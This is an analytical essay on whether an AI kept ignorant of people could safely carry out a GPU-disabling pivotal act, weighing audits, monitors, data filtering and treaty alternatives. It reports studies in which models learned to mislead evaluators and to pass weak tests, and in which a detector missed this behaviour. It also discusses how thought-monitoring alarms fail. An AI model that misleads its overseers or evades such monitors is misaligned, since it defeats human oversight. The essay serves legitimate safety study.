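Kumar and Garrabrant explain in *Thoughts on Human Models* that the compromise requires either people or other systems that do not model people to turn useful tasks into "well-specified, human-independent tasks". The operators choose an aim, rewrite it as a problem that leaves people out, and receive a design from the AI. They then audit the design, decide whether and how to use it, and handle the public's reaction.

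Kumar and Garrabrant's own example, a mass transit system for a new city, shows how hard the rewriting is. Suppose the aim is to let people get around quickly. The operators divide the city into zones and draw up a table in which T_ij is the number of trips per hour from zone i to zone j. If t_ij(x) is how long that trip takes under design x, the AI has to find the x that minimizes

Σ T_ij × t_ij(x)

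within a fixed budget. It could solve this problem just as well if the trips were parcels.

But the operators have left things out. Most passengers would rather spend five minutes on a moving train than on a cold platform, so the operators have to decide how many minutes of riding equal a minute of waiting. They also have to forbid routes through the cemetery. Each addition contains a little information about what people care about. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it seems difficult to specify this task without modeling humans at all, because the system is for humans to use.

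More seriously, the table depends on the design. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the city can afford one new line. A northern line would save 10 minutes on each of 1,000 trips an hour, and a southern line would save 12 minutes on each of 700. By the table, the northern line is better, because it saves 10,000 minutes an hour and the southern line saves 8,400. But if the southern line is convenient enough for people to move next to it and double its traffic, it saves 16,800 minutes, assuming the new trips save as much time as the old ones.

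The operators can correct for this without giving the AI a human model. They ask it for several designs, have human planners forecast the traffic under each, and choose one. But if they want the AI to improve the designs further, they have to give it feedback. Accepting or rejecting a design conveys at most one bit, so twenty verdicts give the AI at most twenty bits of information about people. Twenty revised traffic tables for a city with 100 zones contain 200,000 numbers, and they show how people's movements changed each time the design did. The operators therefore have to trade off how much the AI can help against how much it learns about people.

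The later steps are easier to keep away from the AI. The operators audit the design process by running the AI in a sealed test environment, first on data from a made-up city and then on data from much stranger ones. If the results satisfy them, they run it on data from the real city. They may then decide to build one line first, or to wait until after an election. If shopkeepers object to the construction, the operators can compensate them without giving the AI any information about them.

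Operators of the GPU plan would follow the same steps, but they would use a physical description of what to destroy and what to spare instead of the traffic table. The main difference is that chip owners would look for ways around the machines, while passengers have no reason to defeat a transit system. Whenever the owners found a way, the operators would have to amend the description. Each amendment would give the AI some information about what people had just done.

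### More independent audits

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The safety case for this compromise consists of four claims about an AI that does not model people: audits of its work are more trustworthy, its bugs do less damage, it knows too little to manipulate its overseers, and monitors can treat any thought it has about minds as a warning sign. People have made these claims about such AIs in general, and it is a separate question whether the claims still hold once operators give the AI the results of their strategy.

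The claim about audits comes from Kumar and Garrabrant, and a little probability makes it precise. Let g be the share of the AI's designs that are good, a the chance that auditors pass a good design, and f the chance that they pass a bad one. The share of passed designs that are good is

ga / (ga + (1 − g)f)

Suppose half the designs are good, and the auditors pass 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the designs they pass are good. If the AI learns what auditors find convincing and so gets 60% of the bad designs passed, only 60% of the designs they pass are good, even though the auditors are just as careful and the AI is just as good an engineer.

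In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured f before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce what human raters approve of, usually with an automatic stand-in for the raters. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. The training barely made the models more accurate, but it made them more convincing. In one setup, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers about the texts before training and 65.1% after. For programs, the rate rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models picked out or invented evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed the tests evaluators thought of.

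The models were small and the evaluators were in a hurry, so the effect might be smaller with patient experts. In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues did not have enough human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which is roughly how their evaluators checked code. The model became better at fooling people although no person had rated its programs during training. A human-blind AI rewarded for passing two simple tests might learn the same thing, so keeping an AI ignorant of people protects an audit only if the auditors check something the training did not.

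Kumar and Garrabrant admit that the problem never goes away entirely. If the operators reject a flawed design, adjust the AI and try again, they gradually select for flaws they cannot see. But they repeat this far fewer times than a training process does. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early work on this kind of training, reports training a language model for about two million episodes, while operators who audit a transit system might go through twenty rounds.

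### Bugs that do less damage

Developers may build a slightly different AI from the one they intended, because they made a programming error or misunderstood what they were doing. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore want every design close to the intended one to be safe too. They think an AI that has learned what people want is less likely to meet this condition, because an error can make it use that knowledge against people.

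*Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives the extreme case of an AI that contains an exact mathematical description, V, of everything people value, and acts to maximize V. If an error reversed one sign, the AI would minimize V instead, and could use V to find exactly the outcomes people consider worse than death. An AI without such a description lacks the information to find those outcomes, even if a sign is reversed. For example, if the transit AI maximized total travel time instead of minimizing it, it would keep trains from ever arriving.

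One possible repair is to keep V and add a decoy, a harmless event that the AI rates as worse than anything else, such as a certain string of characters appearing on a piece of paper. An AI with a reversed sign would then cover the universe with pieces of paper. Yudkowsky doubts that the simple form of this would work, because an AI that wanted to avoid the event would notice that only the decoy was likely to cause it, and would have a reason to leave the decoy out of any successor. For an early AI, he prefers not to describe human values in full.

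*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes a sign error during the 2019 experiments, when a code change reversed the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the term that keeps the model close to natural language, so the model kept writing fluently. The researchers had told their raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep until the training had finished. The model could find the worst possible output so efficiently only because it had learned something about what the raters disliked.

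More recent work suggests that a program's representation of people's preferences can be reversed without a sign error. According to *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), training a reward model, a program that scores text as human raters would, on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one subject area was enough to invert its preferences in seven others. The same data had a less complete effect on the underlying language model. The researchers chose this data deliberately, so we can't infer from the result how often such reversals happen by accident.

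An AI that cares about human values is also open to extortion, since anyone who knows what it cares about can threaten those things. A human-blind AI can't be extorted this way, although a government could still threaten its operators.

This claim covers only the worst outcomes. Yudkowsky thinks that any AI powerful enough for a pivotal act is unavoidably close to one that destroys the world, and killing everybody requires no knowledge of what they value. He compares ordinary catastrophes to a calculator's wrong answer, such as −34 for 17 + 17. The designers can't make the calculator unable to represent −34, so they try to prevent the errors that would produce it. A small mistake could turn machines that melt GPUs into machines that melt medical equipment, and keeping the AI from thinking about people wouldn't help prevent that.

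### Too little knowledge to manipulate anyone

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a small change is enough to turn an AI that models people accurately into one that uses the model to manipulate them. An AI that knows nothing about people might still produce a misleading design, but only by accident.

The difference matters most when the operators need an explanation. An AI whose plan is too complicated for people to follow can explain it only by choosing words that will put the operators into a state it classifies as understanding. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* treats this as obviously dangerous. A con artist also chooses words for their effect on the listener. The paper recommends that the AI instead think, as far as possible, in concepts its operators already use, so that they can read its reasoning directly.

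Auditing a design would be fairly easy for a transit system, because engineers can read a map and a timetable, but much harder for machines built from billions of atoms. A human-blind AI would also be bad at explaining its designs, because it could not tell which part its readers had misunderstood. Another of the fictional principles might help. The operators could ask a separate part of the system yes-or-no safety questions, such as whether a design has any effects beyond the first year, and keep the answers from the part that searches for designs. This would help them with the audit without giving them an explanation designed to win them over.

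### An alarm for thoughts about minds

Garrabrant told the audience in 2021 that the 2019 post had left out his strongest reason for avoiding human models. He had come to think that the main advantage was easier oversight, because monitors might be able to enforce a ban on all thoughts about people but had no hope of detecting only the manipulative ones.

Wen and colleagues provide some support for his pessimism. They tried a detector that had scored 99.3%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%, at recognizing when a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs was doing so. On their own models, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it, the detector did no better than chance. Garrabrant's simpler detector could have the same problem. Developers would probably test it on thoughts about people that they had planted, and it might miss those that arise by themselves.

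Yudkowsky's nanotechnology project includes such an alarm. He says that if it goes off, the developers should treat it as proof that their basic safety assumptions have failed and end the whole line of research. If they only stop the train of thought that triggered it and let the AI continue, he expects the twentieth such thought to go undetected and kill everyone.

Shutting everything down at the first alarm could make a large difference, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the detector catches each thought about minds 95% of the time, and that its misses are independent. If developers only block the thoughts it catches and let the AI keep running, they have a 64% chance of missing at least one of the first twenty. If they shut everything down at the first alarm, the AI has only a 5% chance of getting even one thought past them, and about a 1 in 8,000 chance of getting the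 first three past. The misses might well not be independent, though, because an AI that thinks in a way the detector can't read would get all its thoughts past.

Because of false alarms, developers could follow the rule only if their detector were extraordinarily accurate. If an AI had 10,000 thoughts a minute and one innocent thought in a million triggered a false alarm, the alarm would go off every 100 minutes on average. No laboratory would abandon its project that often, so the developers would be tempted to make the alarm less sensitive.

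Hubinger points out that even a perfect alarm would leave a gap if it monitored only the AI itself, because a model that never thinks about anything outside science and engineering could still create another model that does. He sees two ways to prevent this. Developers could try to stop the AI from running any internal search for ways to achieve a goal, or they could make sure that any such search is myopic, meaning that it ignores consequences beyond the immediate task. He hopes that either would be easier in an AI that doesn't model people, because modeling an agent tends to make a system more like one. According to Arbital, even with this restriction, developers would still have to solve most of the problem of making an AI that accepts correction.

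### Spending the advantage on safety

An AI can pass all these tests and still be pointless. Hubinger, who compares eleven proposals for safe AI, says that doing nothing is quite safe but just as unacceptable as an unsafe proposal, because it leaves the danger from everyone else's AI. A proposal can reduce that danger by showing others how to build advanced AI safely, helping with alignment research, or giving the AI's owner a decisive strategic advantage.

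For STEM AI, he relies mostly on the advantage the owner would gain from the AI's inventions and then use to align more useful kinds of AI. People would carry out every step after the invention, and they would meet much less resistance than the operators of the GPU plan, since few would object to the sale of a cure for cancer. But a fortune would not stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. The owner's lead would have to last long enough for the alignment research to succeed, or be large enough to persuade rivals to wait.

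Hubinger worries that the inventions might make advanced AI easier to build. For example, nanotechnology that could take chips apart atom by atom could presumably also assemble better ones, and anyone who copied it would have cheap computing power. The human operators would therefore also have to plan how to keep the inventions from spreading.

STEM AI is also the only one of the eleven proposals that cannot do alignment work. Developers could partly make up for this by focusing it on technologies that help human researchers, such as whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a person's brain on a computer). The AI would solve only the physical and biological problems, and the copied researchers would do the thinking about people. Hubinger is unsure whether this is possible or how much it would help.

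The sceptical commenter on Arbital's entry doubts that anyone would choose this approach, and says it would be "shocking" if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. They might if a very well-coordinated group had taken over the world, or if the world as a whole had become very well coordinated. Operators who supply their own strategy recover some of the lost usefulness, but they still have to plan at human speed. A rival whose AI also does the planning would not have that limit, so the operators would need either a long lead or an agreement that held the rival back.

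## Whether operator-supplied strategy undoes the safety case

The safety case for a human-blind AI assumes that the AI knows nothing about people. But operators who plan the strategy have to tell the AI what it requires, which depends on what people do. Critics can object that the AI gradually learns about people this way, because the instructions leak information and each failure forces the operators to reveal more. They can also object that human planners are too slow and that a few people end up holding a decisive technology, objections that would apply even if the AI learned nothing about people.

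### What a specification tells the AI

Shah's argument about bits gives a way to measure leakage. If N designs fit the operators' specification before they add a requirement and M designs fit afterwards, the requirement supplies

log₂(N/M)

bits about what they want. A rule that the machines must spare medical equipment supplies three bits if it eliminates seven designs in eight. Ten rules of that strength supply 30 bits, enough to pick one design out of about a billion.

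Shah used "information about what people want" very broadly, so even a general preference for plans with few side effects counts as a few bits of it. The operators might therefore hope to keep the specification short by asking for melted chips and no other changes. Shah doubted that so few bits would be enough. He worried that a limit on side effects strict enough to prevent every catastrophe would produce an AI that never does anything. In the GPU plan, melting a chip also stops whatever the chip was running, so a strict limit would forbid melting it. The operators have to specify which side effects they accept, and doing so gives the AI some information about people.

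Kumar and Garrabrant accept much of this, and in *Thoughts on Human Models* they use the term "implicit human models" for the information about people that leaks through a task. Shah goes further, claiming that safety proposals appear to avoid human models only because their supporters argue that the proposals are safe without showing that they are useful.

The GPU plan would reveal more to the AI about how people respond than most engineering projects would, because the operators would have to amend the description of what to melt whenever owners found a way around it. If an amendment adds a redesigned chip, the AI can learn that the old description was no longer sufficient and what it missed. After several such amendments, a good scientist would begin to suspect that something was adapting to the machines.

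A defender can reply that a bit about the design isn't necessarily a bit about people. A requirement that the machines work in deep cold might mean that an owner has moved some chips, or only that winter is coming. The operators can also limit how much they reveal. Let R be what people did, S the specification and A the AI's internal state. If the AI's only source of information about R is S, then

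I(A; R) ≤ I(S; R) ≤ H(S)

so the AI cannot learn more about people's response than the specification contains. If the operators choose every amendment from a fixed list of 32 physical requirements, each one carries at most 5 bits, and twenty of them carry at most 100. A computer needs about that much to store twelve letters.

But a few bits can reveal a lot to someone who already has the right background knowledge. About 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that leading language models can name many authors from a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. They don't infer everything about people reliably. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes six leading models misjudging an author's age. But these models learned from enormous amounts of human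 writing, whereas a human-blind AI given the same text would have no names to choose from. How much the leak matters depends on whether the AI can acquire the missing background some other way.

### Experiments on withheld knowledge

Developers already filter training text to keep dangerous knowledge out of language models, and several groups have tested whether the models acquire it anyway.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology text out of the training data, as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The filtered models scored no better than chance on one form of the test of this knowledge and showed no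 loss of general ability. They also resisted relearning the subject during 300 million tokens of further training on it.

O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models had no stored knowledge of the subject, but they answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Operators' amendments would also reach a human-blind AI through the prompt.

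O'Brien and colleagues could block this with another safeguard, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject. That safeguard failed when they combined the abstract with further training. Circuit breaking would not suit the GPU plan anyway, because the AI has to use the amendments.

Filtering can also fail because the remaining text implies what the filter removed. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, further training on the distances between known cities and five places identified only by number. Each place had about 5,000 examples, none of which used a known city within 2,000 km of it. No single example was enough to identify a place, but the trained models still answered questions about the country, the city and the local food much better than chance. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks given to both, although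 the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found something similar in GPT-4o. The model used facts it had learned about fictitious chatbots to infer which one had produced a set of examples. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this. Such inferences would be hard for monitors to catch because the model never writes them down.

These models already had relevant knowledge. GPT-3.5, for example, could recognize Paris by its distances because it had read about Paris. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, studied chess models that had never been taught to reply to check. They found that ordinary chess had taught the models most of what makes a good reply, but not that they had to reply. They trained some models only on games in which nobody gives check, so these models never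 saw a king under attack. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for normally trained models. In a related experiment, the models saw replies to check but never practised predicting them. One of these put about half its probability on moves that ignored the check.

When Marosi and Antal restored the missing practice, the chess models needed less than 1% of the data that a new model needs, or 3.1–7.5% counting a warm-up that contained none of the missing material. An invented rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as the real one, so much of the reduction came from what the models had already learned about chess. The pattern also held for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on only 3% of the usual text about Rust, a programming language. It recovered half its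 deficit in recognizing Rust terms with 2.1% of the data that an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) is more encouraging for a human-blind AI. Rathi and Radford removed medical content token by token from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the reduction was only about 30-fold. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, and the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

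Marosi and Antal can account for both studies' results. As a filtered model improves, it falls further behind an unfiltered model on the withheld subject, but it needs less data to catch up. They also point out that O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens were only 0.055% of the original training, whereas their own Rust model received up to 13%. The biology models might have learned the withheld subject if they had been given more data.

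Filters miss some unwanted text, and a model normally learns from that text as fully as from any other. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a way to confine unwanted knowledge to one part of a network so that developers can remove it. When 144 million tokens of unwanted text escaped detection, the model learned about as much from them as an ordinary model learns from 965,000. Larger models learned less from such text, but the largest had only 64 million parameters, far fewer than any AI that could invent nanotechnology would have.

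### How far the results apply to knowledge of people

These experiments all concern subjects with fairly clear boundaries. Text about Rust made up 0.22% of Marosi and Antal's web text, and a program could find most of it by its syntax. But nearly everything people write contains information about people. A filter strict enough to remove it would leave almost nothing, so developers would probably have to use simulations and laboratory measurements instead. Nobody has tested how much a powerful AI would infer about people from such data.

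The chess results suggest where the AI would get a model of how people respond. When Marosi and Antal removed practice on related positions, in which a careless move would expose the king, the amount the model learned about check without being taught fell by 63%. The corresponding material for people would be anything about agents that pursue goals and respond to obstacles. A human-blind AI might get some of that from animal behaviour, or from the countermeasures against its own machines.

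O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well against precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, and poorly against general tendencies such as toxic language. Knowledge of people includes both. A defence minister's name is a precise fact, and an AI that has never encountered it can't deduce it from physics. The tendency of owners to resist losing their property is very general, and an AI that understood agents might guess it.

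Model size also matters. The filtered models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford warn that filtering might become less effective again in much more capable models, which could learn a withheld subject from a few examples in the prompt. They note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English documents that contained only occasional bits of French.

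Leakage therefore seems to be a real problem, but a slower one than the objection suggests. The experiments make it likely that a capable AI could use whatever its operators told it and infer somewhat more. They don't show that a hundred bits about chip owners would be enough for it to learn to manipulate anybody. To manipulate its operators, the AI would need to know about them, and amendments about chips contain very little information about the operators.

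### New instructions after each failure

As opponents find ways around a specification, the operators revise it, and it reveals more about how those opponents respond. The first revision might only add a new kind of chip to the description. By the tenth, the operators may be asking for machines that keep working when the chips change after every attack, which is a problem about an opponent even if it is worded in physical terms.

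Repetition also increases the chance of a bad mistake, even if the AI learns nothing. In the earlier audit example, 90% of the designs that passed were good, so operators who deploy one have a 10% chance of deploying a bad design. If they deploy twenty over the life of a ban, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad design is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Kumar and Garrabrant's point that auditing selects only weakly for hidden flaws doesn't help here, because a few bad designs in the open world might be enough to cause serious harm.

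The best answer to the learning problem is for the operators to give each task to a fresh copy of the AI with no memory of the previous ones. They can do this because an AI that has only read an amendment in its prompt has not stored it. The new copy would see the latest specification but not the sequence of changes, which would be the clearest sign of an opponent. Trying to erase the amendments from a copy trained on them would be much less reliable. Marosi and Antal's chess models needed 5 to 20 times as much data to learn a skill they had never been taught as to recover one that had been removed.

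Lessons can also be narrow. Marosi and Antal taught a chess model 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which a player cannot block. The model got much better at answering knight checks but slightly worse in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. Likewise, an AI that had dealt with one countermeasure might be no better at anticipating a different kind.

Fresh copies help less over time because the latest specification still contains everything the operators have learned. Similarly, someone who reads only the current edition of a tax code can tell that people have been trying to avoid paying. The operators could hide the pattern by adding unnecessary requirements, but each one makes the machines harder to design.

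This objection therefore gets stronger the longer the AI has to keep working. It is weak against a single design job with one carefully written specification, but strong against a ban that has to last decades, which is the only version Yudkowsky counts as pivotal.

### Opponents who adapt faster than operators can plan

Suppose that people find a way around the machines T days after each repair, on average, and that the operators need d days to understand what has happened and deploy a new design. The ban is then broken for a fraction

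d / (T + d)

of the time. If T is 100 and d is 25, that is 20%. If opponents get faster and T falls to 25, it is 50%. If an AI that understands people could do the operators' planning and bring d down to one day, it would be about 4%. These numbers are invented, but they show why operators who started out determined to do the strategy themselves might change their minds.

The speed objection weakens if the GPU plan works, because opponents then lose most of the computing power they would need to run fast AI planners of their own, and have to plan at roughly human speed too. The objection is therefore strongest before the machines start, while rivals still have all their chips, and again if the ban begins to fail. The operators can also plan for the obvious countermeasures in advance, so they only have to think quickly about unexpected ones.

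The operators might still want help with forecasts, but they could get it from an ordinary language model, which already knows a great deal about people, instead of the human-blind AI. In October 2025 the best human forecasters were still ahead of the best language models on ForecastBench, a running comparison of the two, but the models had been catching up. The operators might use a model even before it overtakes human forecasters, because during a crisis a slightly worse forecast that arrives in a minute can be more useful than a better one that takes a week.

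A separate adviser would keep the engineering AI ignorant of people, at least at first. However, the safety case for that AI would not cover the adviser, which could mislead the operators in all the ways they had hoped to avoid. If the adviser also wrote the specifications, it would give the engineering AI more detailed information about people than the operators would have given, and faster than they could check it. A fairly weak adviser, whose advice the operators understood and could reject, would be much less dangerous. But the operators would seem to have little reason to keep a weak adviser if the ban were failing and a stronger one were available.

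The objection shows that the arrangement relies on the operators' restraint, which will be hardest to maintain when the plan is going badly. Operators may still not hand over the strategy, since governments have kept some decisions with humans even when that made them slower to act.

### A few people with a decisive technology

An AI that does what its operators ask is safe for other people only if the operators ask for acceptable things. Kumar and Garrabrant connected their doubts about giving such an AI to a few people with what the AI safety writer Wei Dai calls the human-safety problem. The problem is roughly that people may behave badly or judge poorly when they have far more power than they are used to. Machines that can destroy any chip on Earth would give their owners that much power.

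Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that advanced AI could remove an old check on such power. Seizing a country has traditionally required many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some might refuse. AI that does their work makes their refusal matter less. Operators of the GPU plan would need even fewer people to cooperate, because the machines copy themselves and work without crews.

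Human-blindness may make this worse. An AI that understood people could recognize that an order would kill thousands of them, and refuse it. A human-blind AI receives only a physical description and cannot tell what the order is for. Other researchers have suggested that a language model may have to understand harmful behaviour to resist it, and O'Brien and colleagues think this could be true of general tendencies such as compliance with harmful requests.

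Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it was never taught. They trained models to refuse medical questions, and the model that had never learned any medicine refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one. It probably learned to react to unfamiliar words. That would not help with the GPU plan, because a malicious operator would write the order in familiar physics terms.

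Supporters of human-blind AI can answer that this danger should not count against human-blindness alone, because every AI powerful enough for a pivotal act creates it. An AI that understands people is more useful to operators who mean harm, since it can also write their propaganda. An AI that refuses bad orders must have values of its own, and getting those values right is the problem that Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to avoid.

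There are also ordinary ways to limit the operators. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend giving several institutions access to the most powerful AI, so that no small group has it to itself. For the GPU plan, operators in different organizations could each hold a key, and the machines could start only if all of them agreed. This would protect against one bad operator, but each new key-holder might reveal the plan or block it, so a secret project can't easily have independent supervision.

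Misuse is thus a strong objection to carrying out the plan but a weak objection to the AI's design. If the plan succeeded, the world would have to trust whoever controlled the machines for as long as the ban lasted.

### The four claims with strategy included

The case for a human-blind AI is an inability argument, meaning that the system is considered safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues show why anyone making such an argument has to specify the setting. For their filtered models, the argument would have been sound when the prompt contained only a question, but adding the abstract to the prompt would have made it wrong, even with the models' parameters unchanged.

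Here the setting includes everything the operators tell the AI. The table compares a single design job, based on one physical specification, with a long ban in which the operators keep adding requirements to counter how people respond.

| Claim about a human-blind AI | Single design job | Long ban with repeated amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of its work are more trustworthy | Survives, if auditors check things the training did not | Weakens: many audits, some failures, and growing pressure to hurry |
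| Its bugs do less damage | Survives for the very worst outcomes only | Weakens slightly: the specification lists more of what people value |
| It knows too little to manipulate its overseers | Survives | Weakens slowly, and fails if the AI takes over the strategy |
| Any thought about minds is a warning sign | Survives, if the detector works | Fails: the task itself calls for thoughts about an opponent |

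The claim about bugs weakens because the operators, to keep the machines from hurting anyone, have to describe what to spare, such as hospitals and water supplies. An error that reversed this part of the specification would turn it into a list of targets. That would be terrible, but the list would still be far from a complete description of human values.

Operator-supplied strategy weakens the alarm more than any other part of the safety case. Detecting thoughts about people may be fairly easy, because Rathi and Radford found that simple classifiers could use the internal states of their filtered models to tell medical text from other text almost as well as with unfiltered ones. But the classifiers had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, which fits Garrabrant's view that monitors could enforce only a total ban on thoughts about people. Such a ban works only if the job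 never requires those thoughts. Once the operators ask for machines that withstand a chip maker's next redesign, the AI will have to think about people to do its work, and this will set off the alarm. The operators would then have to switch off the alarm or abandon the plan.

The operators could keep the alarm by doing all the reasoning about opponents themselves and passing on only physical requirements. This is the purest version of the compromise and the most vulnerable to the speed objection.

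### Honesty toward the operators and safety for everyone else

The four claims support the conclusion that the AI will not deceive its operators, but not that the whole undertaking is safe. Safety also requires that the operators mean well, predict governments accurately and keep control of the machines, so the plan could start a war even if the AI is completely honest.

Kumar and Garrabrant would probably agree. All the dangers they list in *Thoughts on Human Models* come from the AI and what it knows, and they treat using it well as a separate problem. On this reading, human-blindness was meant only to keep the AI honest with its operators, so its failure to prevent wars is not a design flaw.

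The reply is fair, but it leaves open how much the AI's honesty is worth if the strategy is likely to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI that models people has a 20% chance of deceiving its operators and one that doesn't has a 5% chance. Suppose also that the strategy works one time in ten if the AI is honest and never if it is not. The undertaking then succeeds 8% of the time with the first AI and 9.5% with the second, so the lower risk of deception raises the success rate by only 1.5 percentage points.

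Some failures are worse than others, however. If the operators' strategy fails early, they may be arrested and the world left much as it was, but if an AI that can design nanotechnology deceives them, everyone may die. Human-blindness cuts the chance of deception from 20% to 5% in this example, which is a large gain even if the GPUs survive. But operators benefit only if they would have used a powerful AI anyway. If the promise of a safer AI persuades them to attempt a plan they would otherwise not have tried, their risk of being deceived by their own AI rises from zero to 5%, and they add the risk of a war.

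## Disabling hardware by agreement or threat between states

A team that melts the world's GPUs has to act before governments can stop it. Governments could also restrict AI hardware themselves, by agreement or by threatening each other's projects. Both approaches have to account for how people respond from the start, and neither needs an AI that can invent nanotechnology.

### Critch's argument against planning a pivotal act

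In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (April 2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued that AGI developers should not plan to shut down everyone else's projects by force. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought they should. Critch shared their fear, which was similar to Yudkowsky's, that if other projects kept running after one group built a safe AGI, another would probably build an unsafe one. But he denied that the first group would therefore have to destroy the others' hardware. He argued that long before it had AGI, the group would probably develop abilities that surprised people. It could show these to neutral, influential outsiders who had thought them impossible, and the outsiders could then help regulate AI.

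Critch thinks that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. The project has to hire people who will tolerate an adversarial stance toward the rest of the world, and they will find it hard to collaborate with other institutions. As the team grows, its members no longer all know one another and start to suspect that new colleagues with different opinions might abandon the plan. If the team gets a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves.

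Rivals also learn of the intention, for example when staff change jobs. This gives them more reason to race. They may also fear that an attack on their hardware might go wrong and physically hurt them.

This argument applies almost unchanged to a human-blind AI, because the harm comes from what staff and rivals believe and can begin years before the AI exists. Human-blindness would help only with Critch's separate worry that an AGI used for such an act might be deceptive.

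Critch thinks humanity should have some means of disabling hardware in emergencies, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet, but that AGI developers should not be the ones planning to build them.

One commenter replied that people who talk about pivotal acts imagine a world where most organizations don't share their worry, so telling them that this is a job for the United Nations is useless if they can't convince it. The commenter thought these people were more pessimistic than Critch about persuading institutions, and had not made a logical mistake. Another commenter suspected that most of them would admit a pivotal act is unlikely to succeed, but think regulation is even less likely to. The disagreement is therefore largely about how governments will behave.

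A third commenter described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Either alone would be enough in an extreme case, such as being able to build an aligned superintelligence in a basement or already ruling the world. Any realistic plan needs some of both, and needs more of one if it has less of the other. The GPU plan relies almost entirely on technical ability, which is why people hope a human-blind AI might be enough.

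Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, suggests that many people and institutions could change humanity's course through separate acts. This takes more coordination, but he thinks it may be more practicable and involve less extreme risk. Yudkowsky objected, as a commenter on Critch's post paraphrased him, that even one of the examples, an "AI immune system", includes steps outside the Overton window. If every workable plan includes such steps, a process with many participants will also meet political resistance, though more people will be there to deal with it.

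In defence of pivotal acts, *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* argues that some objections are far too general. The belief that heroism never makes a big difference, for instance, doesn't help anyone recognise an exception. This is a fair reply to a rule of thumb, but Critch's points about hiring and racing are more specific.

### An agreement that leaves the chips working

Researchers at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, have drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last for decades. Both countries must take part, because if the United States paused alone, Chinese companies would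 catch up in about six months.

Under the agreement, owners could keep their working chips and go on running existing AI models, but any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors monitor. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have 120 days to gather the chips covered by this rule. Large data centers could stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

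The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. MIRI's *Summary* explains that runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would be free of oversight.

These limits fit together. On fairly optimistic assumptions, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second during training, so n of them complete a run of F operations in

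F / (n × 10¹⁵)

seconds. Sixteen chips would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. People with a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could therefore do some training in secret, but a prohibited run would be impractical.

Better algorithms would undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a training run could match an earlier one that used 27 times as much computation. The agreement would therefore also restrict research on AI algorithms, and inspectors would check this mainly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Their task would be easier because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but a human-blind AI could do little to help interview them.

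### Searching for undeclared chips

Scher and colleagues don't think it would be enough to ask owners to declare their chips. Some would refuse, and China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. In their plan, each government therefore searches its own territory, using compulsory reports, sales records, inspections and offers to buy chips. Other governments then use satellite images, electricity data and their own intelligence services to check that it hasn't missed or hidden any. They would also have to look for smuggled chips.

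The search would begin with the largest clusters, which are the easiest and most urgent to find. For several cluster sizes, the table compares the deadline for finding the clusters with the time a cluster of that size would need for a run of 10²⁴ operations.

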